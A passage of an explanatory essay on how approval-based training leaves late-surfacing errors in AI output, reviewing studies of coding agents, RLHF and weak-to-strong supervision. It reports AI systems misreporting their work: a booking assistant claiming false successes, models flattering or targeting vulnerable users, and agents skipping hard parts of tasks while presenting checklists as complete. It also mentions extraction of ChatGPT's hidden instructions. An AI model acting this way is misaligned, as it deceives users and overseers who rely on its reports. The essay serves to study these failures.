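The shop experiment is directly relevant to the premise that errors evaluators miss also take longer to surface. If only the consequences can reveal an error, the chance of detecting it is the chance that they arrive before the rating. An error that surfaces within a minute may affect the rating, but one that surfaces next month can't. The timing of feedback therefore links detectability to latency without any assumption about how people read. This link doesn't apply to errors that a careful reader could spot from the text.

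Errors that surface late may still surface soon after the rating. Liang and colleagues decided when the outcome would appear, so their experiment can't measure how long errors take to surface. A false claim about a television would probably come to light the first time somebody used the feature. Training on immediate feedback made such errors far more common. They were almost invisible to the customer at the time of the rating, but a single purchase exposed them.

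Evaluators who see more of the consequences before giving feedback still miss any that come later. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the later steps can change the comparison between two outputs by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the largest possible difference in benefit at any one step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, evaluators with 30 days of hindsight could still miss up to 73% of the largest possible total difference, while those with a year would miss at most 2.5%. These figures are worst cases, and a week of hindsight is enough if the important consequences all arrive in the first week.

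Hindsight with a short horizon also filters out mostly the errors that surface early. In the earlier filtering example, 30.5 errors remained after one review, with a mean latency of 109 days. Suppose the developers then watch the accepted work for 30 days and remove every error that surfaces, and that errors of each type surface at a constant rate. They remove all the obvious errors and about 9.5 of the 15 subtle ones, but only 0.9 of the 9.5 hidden ones. About 14 errors remain, and these take another 194 days to surface on average.

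### When only some users reward bad answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the user asked an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant usually didn't mention the error and often said the booking had succeeded.

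The user will discover that lie when they try to travel, if not sooner. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant no longer learned to claim false successes, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filtering therefore led to an error that is harder to discover, because someone who stays at home on such advice may never find out that the booking tool was broken.

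In another task, simulated users wanted a chatbot's support for harmful habits such as gambling or drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users and to behave well with the rest. It could tell the two groups apart by their descriptions. In the main experiment, these hinted that the minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without that hint.

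A developer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve the 2%. Standard tests also missed the harmful behaviour. The model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original on published benchmarks for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

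Language models played all these users, following instructions from the researchers that made the users reward bad answers. The experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. In one task, simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The booking task needs a weaker assumption, because users can't penalize a failure they don't know about.

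### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, at the time the default model in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

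The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

Among other changes, the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

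This is the company's own early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separated the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could have contributed. User ratings were probably part of the cause, but we can't say how much they contributed.

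The checks before release failed in a way the theory predicts. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval couldn't expose the problem, because winning users' approval was part of it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

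This case counts against the simple claim that errors which pass review surface late, because the error passed several kinds of review and surfaced within days. A likely reason is that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The number of users is also a likely reason for the early peak of faults in IBM's operating system. The ChatGPT behaviour also appeared in many conversations, which people could compare in public.

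However, only the general pattern surfaced in four days. If the model praised a bad business plan on the Friday, the plan's author may have taken months to discover the mistake, or may never have connected the failure with ChatGPT. Milder sycophancy may also have lasted longer. OpenAI wrote that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but its account doesn't show when the tendency began.

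### Users and paid annotators

The ratings in the work by Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI and in the simulated shop all came from users, real or imitated. Much RLHF relies instead on paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and judge answers to other people's questions. Users have a personal stake in the answer, so they may enjoy agreement more than an annotator would. They also reveal a lot about themselves. By contrast, Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. This limit doesn't apply when annotators hold the conversations themselves.

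The two kinds of judgment can conflict. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline in a live test. Its helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Anybody reading the replies could notice the extra goodbyes. A less visible problem was that the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it gave little protection against errors that sounded friendly.

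The finding about targeted users therefore mostly does not apply to annotators, and the GPT-4o case applies only in part, since OpenAI blamed a signal from users for weakening one that had worked better. The timing problem still applies, because an annotator who compares two travel plans is also predicting how the trip would go, and the plans themselves influence that prediction. Annotators can reduce the problem by looking up facts, which the shop's customers could not do, but they will rarely learn how anything turned out.

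Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to fool than users, so they regard the human study by Wen and colleagues as a conservative estimate of what training on user ratings would do. That seems right for flattery and targeting, but it is less clear for errors that show up only in use, because a user can come back and complain. Developers could collect those later judgments, but they are harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that users with a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. They chose hearts as their training signal and warned that very long-term signals, such as continued use, can be much harder to model. Continued use is also a poor measure of correctness, since an undiscovered error gives a user no reason to leave.

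## Do errors in current AI work surface late?

Later judgments are easier to find in software than in conversations with a chatbot, because programmers keep a dated record of every change. When one change repairs a defect that an earlier change introduced, we can count the days between them. Patel and colleagues collected 212 such pairs, including the Pytest fault, and took some care to establish that the earlier change had introduced the defect.

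The researchers began with 11,609 candidate pairs from 35 open-source projects. For some, the maintainers had recorded which change caused the problem. For the rest, the researchers used SZZ, a standard procedure that traces the lines altered by a repair back to the earlier change they came from. The last change to a line isn't always the one that broke it, so a language model checked each SZZ match against the code. The researchers also rebuilt the old versions of each program and ran the tests that came with the repair. They kept a pair only if those tests already failed right after the original change, which confirms that the defect was there by then. These and other checks left 492 pairs, and the researchers chose 212 of them for their benchmark, Foresight-SWE.

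The median gap of 88 days ends with the repair, so it includes the time maintainers took to fix a defect after somebody reported it. In Django, a Python framework for building websites, the median fixed bug took 5.3 days from report to repair, although 22% took more than a month. If the other projects work at a similar pace, most of the 88 days had usually passed before anybody reported the defect. A language model estimated that 125 of the 212 repairs needed less than 15 minutes' work, compared with 47 of the original tasks.

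The collection also leaves out defects that took six years or more to surface, because both changes in a pair had to fall between 2021 and 2026.

### Giving agents the same tasks

Patel and colleagues then gave the original tasks to eleven language models working as coding agents. Each agent received the project as it stood before the original change and a description of the task that didn't mention the defect. The researchers ran the tests for the task, which also check that nothing else has broken, and then the tests added with the later repair. On average, the agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. About three-quarters of the solutions that passed every test for the task therefore failed at least one test for the defect.

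In one task, the agent had to change the order in which a Python library carries out two steps when it builds a class. One step runs a function that the user supplies, often a generator, which produces its values only once. In the new order, the library reads the values twice and gets nothing the second time. A test that supplies an ordinary list would pass, because a program can read a list more than once. All eleven models missed the problem, which can be fixed with one line that stores the values before anything reads them.

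Five of the models also tried to repair the defects after reading a description of them, and succeeded in 91.2% of cases. Repair was easier because the original task was already done, so comparing this rate with the 14.8% exaggerates the importance of noticing the defect. But the same five models completed 74.5% of the original tasks, and avoided the defect in only about a quarter of those, or 19.9% of all cases.

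The researchers also tried asking three models to consider edge cases and details that the task description might have left out.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and avoided the defect | Same, when asked to consider edge cases | Repaired the defect when told about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 32.5% | 91.5% |
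| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 17.0% | 13.7% | 86.3% |

The request helped two of the models considerably and lowered their task completion by only about two points. They could evidently foresee more defects than they normally did. Sonnet 5 did worse with the request, completing only 44.8% of the tasks. Looking for hidden problems can also introduce new ones. When asked to consider edge cases in a task from the networking library aiohttp, Opus 5 anticipated the later repair but also made changes that broke the tests for the original task.

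Agents avoided 18.5% of the defects that cause an error message and 12.5% of those that silently produce a wrong result. Users also find silent errors harder to notice, so this is some support for the idea that the errors most likely to get past a check are the ones that last. The support is indirect because the figures measure what agents foresaw while writing code, not what reviewers would have caught or how long each kind of defect took to surface. Comparing how long silent defects and other defects went unrepaired in the same data could test the idea more directly.

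We can't use the benchmark to judge whether agents are worse than people at this. Patel and colleagues chose only tasks where the original programmer had introduced a defect and the reviewers had missed it, so the people involved failed every time. The 88-day median is for those original changes, which come from ordinary project history. Nobody put the agents' solutions into use and waited to see when they failed.

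The researchers also did not compare any model before and after training on human approval. An agent rewarded for passing visible tests might learn to stop once the stated task works, which would explain why a simple request helped. But it might also stop there because it takes its instructions literally, or because its training never taught it to look further.

### Issues that remain in AI-written code

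To study how long AI errors last in real projects, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 changes by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They ran static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it, on the files before and after each change. They counted a warning as an issue that the assistant had introduced if it appeared only after the change and on a line that the change had altered. They then checked whether the same issue was still in the latest version of the project.

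Of the 464,900 issues they tracked, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the code. In one project, Claude Code wrote a block that ignored every error while loading a file, and somebody fixed it within hours. In another, the agent Devin used a variable it had never defined, which would crash the program whenever it reached that line, but the maintainer didn't remove it for 42 days. A third project had contained a web request without a time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever, since December 2024.

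An issue may remain unfixed after someone has discovered it. Anybody who runs the same analysers will see the same warnings, and a maintainer may know about an unused variable and decide that it isn't worth fixing. Liu and colleagues also count issues as resolved when somebody deletes the file for unrelated reasons, even if nobody ever noticed them. The survival rate therefore measures how long issues take to disappear, which may be longer or shorter than their latency.

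About 89% of these issues were *code smells*, patterns that make a program harder to maintain but may never produce a wrong result, so most of the issues also weren't errors in the sense that matters here. Only 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. Overall, the assistants slightly reduced the number of code smells but increased the number of correctness and security issues. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 of the issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms, and in about 15% of cases the automatic tracking was wrong about whether the issue had survived. They had no comparison group of human changes, because programmers often use AI without recording it.

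The most useful figures for our purposes are the survival rates by age:

| Time since the change | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Older issues were about as likely to survive as recent ones. If every issue had the same chance of disappearing each day, the 21.3% in the first row would imply that fewer than one in 10,000 issues last nine months. The table fits much better if programmers remove most issues soon after they appear and rarely remove the rest. We would expect this if issues differ greatly in how noticeable or troublesome they are. But the table doesn't follow one set of issues over time, because the four groups contain different issues from different projects, and the mix of assistants may have changed too.

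### Why recent code looks cleaner than it is

A change merged yesterday has had almost no time to cause trouble. If we count the defects traced to each change so far, recent changes will look better than old ones even if they are equally faulty. Statisticians call this *right-censoring*. We know only that a defect has not surfaced by the last day of observation.

The effect can be large. Suppose a project accepts changes steadily for 160 days, every 100 changes contain 10 defects, and defects surface at a constant rate with a median latency of 88 days. On day 160, someone divides the changes into four equal periods and counts the defects found so far in each.

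| Period in which the project accepted the change | Average time in use | Real defects per 100 changes | Defects found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 140 days | 10 | 6.7 |
| Second | 100 days | 10 | 5.5 |
| Third | 60 days | 10 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 20 days | 10 | 1.5 |

The count falls by more than three-quarters, although quality hasn't changed. A manager who started using a new model during the third period might easily credit it for the drop.

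The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a standard correction for this. It calculates the chance of remaining free of a known defect one interval at a time, using only the changes that observers could still follow in that interval. Suppose we follow 100 changes for 90 days, and people find defects in 10 of them. Of the other 90, 50 are too recent to follow for longer, and people find defects in 4 of the remaining 40 during the next 90 days. The raw count is 14 defective changes out of 100. But 90% of the changes got through the first interval without a known defect, and 90% of those we could still follow got through the second. The estimated share without a known defect after 180 days is therefore 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the estimated share with one is 19%.

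This correction assumes that the recent changes would have turned out like the older ones. That assumption fails if newer models make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to find. The method also can't estimate how many defects will surface after the longest period of observation.

### Do agents' changes lead to later bugs?

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent contribution into quarters of equal length, and sampled equal numbers of agent and human changes from each quarter. To find changes that had caused bugs, they searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", then used the SZZ algorithm to trace the lines those commits altered back to their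 origin.

In every quarter, the share of changes that had introduced a bug was lower for agents than for people. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter, and even then it was negligible in size. The agents' share also fell over time. The largest drop, between the second and third quarters, was the only statistically significant one between neighbouring quarters.

Right-censoring alone would produce a decline, because bugs in the later quarters' changes had less time to surface. Data collection ended on 20 November 2025. OpenAI had released its coding agent, Codex, only that May, and Codex produced about three-quarters of the merged agent changes in the full data set. If the search for later fixes also ended in November, Codex's changes had been in use for at most about six months. But censoring may not be the whole explanation. In the worked example, the largest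 drop comes at the end, where changes had been in use for the least time, whereas Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found the largest drop in the middle. They suggest that the projects' growing maturity may have contributed.

Comparing agents with people in the same quarter removes much of the problem, since both groups' changes had similar amounts of time to fail. But the problem remains if the two groups' errors take different amounts of time to surface, which is the possibility we want to test. Suppose agents and people both introduce 10 bugs per 100 changes, but people's bugs take 60 days to surface on average and agents' take 120. After 60 days, observers will have found 6.3 of the people's bugs and only 3.9 of the agents'. After a year, they will have found 10.0 and 9.5. The agents' apparent advantage is proportionally largest for the most recent changes and gradually disappears as the changes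 age.

The fourth-quarter result is therefore ambiguous. Agents may have introduced fewer bugs, or their bugs may have taken longer to find. Researchers could tell which by checking the same 4,550 changes again a year later. If the agents' advantage has vanished by then, their bugs took longer to find.

The method of finding bugs adds more uncertainty. Patel and colleagues checked their SZZ matches a second time because the procedure often traces bugs to the wrong change. A message containing the word "fix" may also be about a spelling mistake rather than a bug. And people's changes affected slightly more files than agents' did, which gives SZZ more lines to trace bugs to. Even if these biases are small, they could affect the comparison because the difference between the groups was also small.

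### How long agents' code survives unchanged

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, explicitly accounted for right-censoring. They followed each of almost 649,000 lines of code, from 2,794 merged contributions in 215 projects, until someone changed it or the observation period ended on 31 December 2025. Every line had been in use for at least five months. They compared agents' lines with people's lines in the same project because rewriting is much more common in some projects than in others.

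Agents' code lasted slightly longer than people's. Among lines of the same age that nobody had yet altered, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change on a given day than a person's (a *hazard ratio* of 0.83). This figure weights every contribution equally. Weighting every line equally lets a few enormous contributions dominate, and the resulting ratio of 0.91 is not clearly different from 1. The authorship labels are also imperfect, since agents had made substantial changes in only 87% of the agent-labeled contributions that the researchers checked.

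Rahman and colleagues point out that code may go unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. They reasoned that if agents' code lasted only because its defects surfaced later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that modified it than of those that modified people's code. The shares were similar, at 35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for people's, so the researchers saw no sign of later-surfacing defects within the observation period.

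That test is limited because if agents' defects tend to surface after a year, a study that ends sooner will find few bug fixes for them, just as it would if the defects didn't exist. A higher share of bug fixes would suggest that agents' code has more defects or that people find them sooner. Comparing how old the code was at each bug fix would test latency better, although it would still miss defects that surface after the study ends. Rahman and colleagues also sorted the commits by keywords without checking the results by hand, and warned against treating these shares as defect rates.

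The timing of the changes gives slightly better evidence. In the first two weeks, agents' lines changed at almost the same rate as people's (hazard ratio 1.01). The ratio fell to 0.85 between two weeks and 90 days, and to 0.65 after that. Many late repairs to agents' code would have raised the last figure, and there is no sign of that. But most changes to code aren't repairs, so a modest increase in late repairs could easily go unnoticed.

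If agents' defects resemble those in Foresight-SWE, most but not all would surface within five months. With the same 88-day median and a constant daily chance of discovery for each remaining defect, about 31% would remain undiscovered after 150 days. The real share could be higher, because Foresight-SWE contains only defects that somebody found.

Rahman and colleagues cite two studies that found more early problems in agents' code. In one, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 3.68% of agents' contributions were followed by a repair within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. In the other, Xia and Miller found that agents' code changed about as often as people's but received more bug fixes. These results suggest that agents may introduce more bugs than people do, and that many of them surface quickly. The results don't rule out that agents' remaining bugs take longer to find, because a short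 study mostly detects bugs that surface quickly.

The field studies therefore don't show that errors in agents' code surface later than errors in people's code. They don't rule it out either, because they ended too soon to catch the defects that take longest to surface. All the code in them had also passed some kind of review, so it reflects that filtering as well as whatever the agents learned in training.

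### Work that takes longer to check

Often nothing exposes an error in research, analysis or a long report the way a crash or a wrong number eventually exposes a defective program. Few people record when they discover such errors, and most of the evidence comes from people who use AI systems for this kind of work.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes Ryan Greenblatt's experience with AI agents. He often had them work alone for long periods on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. A project would seem to be going well, and he would realize only later that the model had been much less useful than it seemed.

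In one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce an experiment on the reversal curse, the tendency of language models that learn "A is B" to miss that B is A. He also asked it to test some further ideas and to be thorough. The model often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so in its results, and it tended to skip those that were more difficult and harder to check automatically. Its reports on large tasks often contained long lists of what it had done, sometimes with check marks, which made the work look complete.

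But when Greenblatt asked such a model whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. One question was usually enough to reveal an omission that was hard to detect from the report alone. How long an error like this stays hidden depends on when someone thinks to ask, and a polished report gives them little reason to.

Misleading reports can also delay the discovery of errors. When agents continued a project in which an earlier agent had cheated, they often didn't point out the cheating, partly because they believed the earlier report. A person who joins the project later might have to trace back through several layers of work to find the original error.

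Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping parts of a task where they might clearly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. This would be the same incentive as in the software installation example analysed by Lang and colleagues, where hiding a failure scored better than reporting it. If a grader notices failed experiments but not missing ones, the model learns to leave out the failed ones.

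He doesn't believe that these models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal. He describes a mixture of habits that worked well in training, and says that in many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is a lack of ability. Some of it may also come from how training treated long attempts. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. If training penalized long attempts or cut them off, a model could learn to stop early even with a perfect grader. That would explain the unfinished work, but not the failure to mention it.

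This account describes a pattern, but we can't infer from it how common the pattern is. Greenblatt doesn't say how many tasks there were or give dates from which we could calculate how long errors typically took to surface, and he could report only the errors he eventually noticed. He also says that his way of using AI makes these problems more common and more visible than in ordinary programming. Some people told him that Codex exaggerated less, though they found it less capable on tasks that were hard to specify or check.

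He has the impression that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where checking is hard. This would be particularly important if confirmed. To test it, researchers could ask experts to judge the work of successive models twice, first after a short reading and again after a thorough check. They would need both judgments because rising scores on the first alone would look like progress. If he is right, the gap between the two should grow with each new model.

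Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, and about a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. He was much less optimistic about tasks where experts often disagree and a quick human check doesn't help much. He expects companies to first fix the versions that are easiest to notice and measure, because those get in the way of commercial use. Opus 4.6 already stopped early less often than Opus 4.5.

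Commercial pressure would then act as another filter. Customers complain about the unfinished work they notice and developers correct it, which leaves the omissions that customers haven't noticed. Fewer complaints could mean either that the models had become more honest or that their omissions had become harder to spot.

### When the work is safety research

Safety research by AI agents is one of the cases where discovering errors late could matter most. Bowkis and colleagues argue that approval training will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers miss, and that these may surface only when a misaligned system is already in use.

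Their argument assumes that AI agents will do much of this research, but developers could still decide how much to hand over. Greenblatt expects people will have to rely on AI systems for nearly all safety work once those systems are capable enough. He also thinks the problems he saw already slow safety research slightly more than they slow research on making AI more capable, and that the difference will grow. His reason is that companies will fix the problems that matter most commercially, while much safety work is open-ended and hard to check.

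His experience fits the claim about hidden mistakes, since a reader of the final report would miss the kind of omissions he describes. But it doesn't measure what approval training does to research. Nobody has shown that agents with this training make more hidden mistakes in safety research than similar agents without it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is closer to a direct test, but it used small models on reading questions and short programs.

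How late a hidden mistake surfaces depends on the kind of research. If an agent reports that a monitoring program catches 95% of attacks, another team can rerun the program and may find a mistake within days. If an agent argues that a training method will remain safe in systems far more capable than any that exist, nobody can test that directly yet, so a reviewer has to rely on the reasoning, and a mistake in it may not surface until somebody builds such a system.

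The argument requires only that some serious errors surface after people have acted on the research, not that hidden errors surface later than other errors. Suppose a company decides whether to release a system 90 days after accepting the research behind it, and each error has a constant daily chance of surfacing. People will find 95% of the errors before the decision if errors take an average of 30 days to surface, but only 26% if they take an average of 300 days. Waiting longer could reveal more errors, but only if somebody uses or tests the research in the meantime in a way that could expose them.

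## When does training on human judgment also remove errors humans cannot see?

Training changes a model's general habits as well as its individual answers. Suppose a coding model often fails to read the documentation for the libraries it uses. Evaluators don't see this, but they reject the programs that crash as a result. If the model learns from these rejections to read the documentation, it will also make fewer of the errors that evaluators miss. This is the best argument against the claim that approval training leaves hidden errors in place or adds to them. The worked examples of training left out this effect because they treated each kind of answer separately.

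Suppose the model reads the documentation in 60% of tasks. When it does, 5% of its programs contain a hidden error, and when it doesn't, 20% do, so the overall rate is 11%. If training raises the share of tasks in which it reads the documentation to 95%, the rate falls to just under 6%, even though no evaluator has noticed a hidden error. But the model could also satisfy the evaluators by running each program once and repairing whatever crashes, which would make visible errors rare but leave the rate of hidden errors at 11%.

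Hidden errors should fall along with visible ones under three conditions:

- *Shared cause.* The habit that produces visible errors also produces hidden ones, and training changes the habit itself.
- *Easier correct answers.* The model can produce a correct answer more easily than a convincing wrong one.
- *Random mistakes.* Evaluators' mistakes vary from one judgment to the next, so no kind of wrong answer reliably earns approval.

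The gap between the routine and the hard task in the earlier example is explained by how easily the model can find correct answers. This also explains why accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text, and much of the disagreement between Ngo and Wentworth. Making the model more capable doesn't settle whether training will remove errors humans cannot see, because a more capable model can solve more problems but can also write more convincing wrong answers to the rest.

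### Why random mistakes average out

Suppose evaluators compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. The wrong answer has a visible error in 700 pairs and a hidden error in the other 300. One group of evaluators picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, whether the error is visible or hidden. Another group always rejects answers with visible errors but always prefers answers with hidden errors, perhaps because those answers are shorter.

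| Wrong answer in the pair | Pairs | Votes for the correct answer, random mistakes | Votes for the correct answer, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 700 | 490 | 700 |
| Hidden error | 300 | 210 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

Suppose two groups of evaluators are each right in 70% of comparisons overall. The first group is right 70% of the time whether an error is visible or hidden, while the second always prefers hidden errors to correct answers. A reward model trained on the first group's votes will still score correct answers above both kinds of error, but one trained on the second group's votes will score hidden errors above correct answers. More data helps only with the first group. With nine comparisons against hidden errors, the majority of its votes will be wrong about 10% of the time, and with 99 comparisons, less than once in 10,000. The second group's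 majority will be wrong however many comparisons it makes. If evaluators can't tell hidden errors from correct answers, their votes split evenly, and the reward model can't learn the difference from any number of votes.

Real evaluators share some of their errors, but not all. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation r, then n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, r must be about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3.

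People can also make consistent mistakes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled examples from a task at which language models far outperform people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples, so a consistency check would not have exposed the mistakes.

Developers also can't find a shared mistake by looking for disagreement. Suppose three evaluators estimate that a repair will take 12, 13 and 14 hours. If the true figure is 13, their errors are −1, 0 and 1. If it is 10, their errors are 2, 3 and 4, but the estimates are the same. Li and Cai (2026) make this point in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for models that learn from several supervisors. Disagreements reveal how the supervisors' errors differ, but not the error they all share. Li and Cai estimate this shared error using a small set of reliably correct labels.

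### Reinforcement learning with faulty checkers

Researchers have tested the difference most directly with automatic checkers, whose mistakes they can control. If the mistakes are random, Gupta and Joshi explain, the learning signal shrinks by a factor

J = 1 − false-approval rate − false-rejection rate

where the false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The evaluator in the earlier example of 100 outputs approved 30% of the wrong ones and rejected 10% of the correct ones, so J is 0.6. Learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

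Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and others reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% without the reversals, but a different model collapsed at 30%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tests on programming. Reversing up to 15% of rewards for whole groups of attempts lowered scores by less than two points, but reversing just 10% of rewards for individual samples lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

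Systematic mistakes can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with checkers that wrongly approved answers with a particular feature. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a checker that approved anything containing the word "python" left the model 0.6% accurate, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. When the feature was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward the feature earned. When the checker wrongly approved answers with the feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

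Wrong answers can lower accuracy even without a special word. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used answer keys filled with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, by up to 9 points. The researchers first checked that the answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of such supposedly wrong answers were correct, which may have made models in some earlier experiments look more robust than they were.

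But a checker with systematic gaps doesn't always do harm. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Zhang and others on programming tests that accepted 15.3% of the starting model's samples that a fuller set of tests rejected. Training with the weaker tests inflated the reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the weaker tests missed fewer errors than the 15.3% suggests. Still, the experiment is evidence that a model can learn a task properly from a check that misses some errors.

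### Strong models trained by weaker ones

To measure errors beyond human reach, somebody has to find them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human evaluator:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
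3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

The researchers then calculated the *performance gap recovered*, which is the student's improvement over its supervisor as a share of the improvement that correct labels would have brought. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

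| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | With additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Typically about half | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero to over 40%, depending on the supervisor | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10% | 30–40%, partly by using correct labels to decide when to stop |

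The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, so a model can learn a task better than the labels describe it. On the classification tasks, the best method rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. The results were weakest when the students predicted people's preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without further work, RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

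They also tested whether the kind of mistake matters when the labels' accuracy stays the same. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes perfectly, it hardly improved on them. In the most extreme test, they included the supervisor's answer in every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence method from around 80% to 5%.

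Even without such help, students partly learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory that a strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels.

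Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues doubted that this would hold for human supervisors. The students had never trained on small models' predictions, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so may be able to predict human mistakes much more easily.

According to later theory, a student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In an example by Li and Cai, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The error of the student trained on each set depends only on whether the supervisors' largest mistakes are of a kind the student can learn. It is 6 if they are and 3 if they aren't. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found that, in its framework, training on biased labels doesn't lead a model to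 the true answer even with unlimited data.

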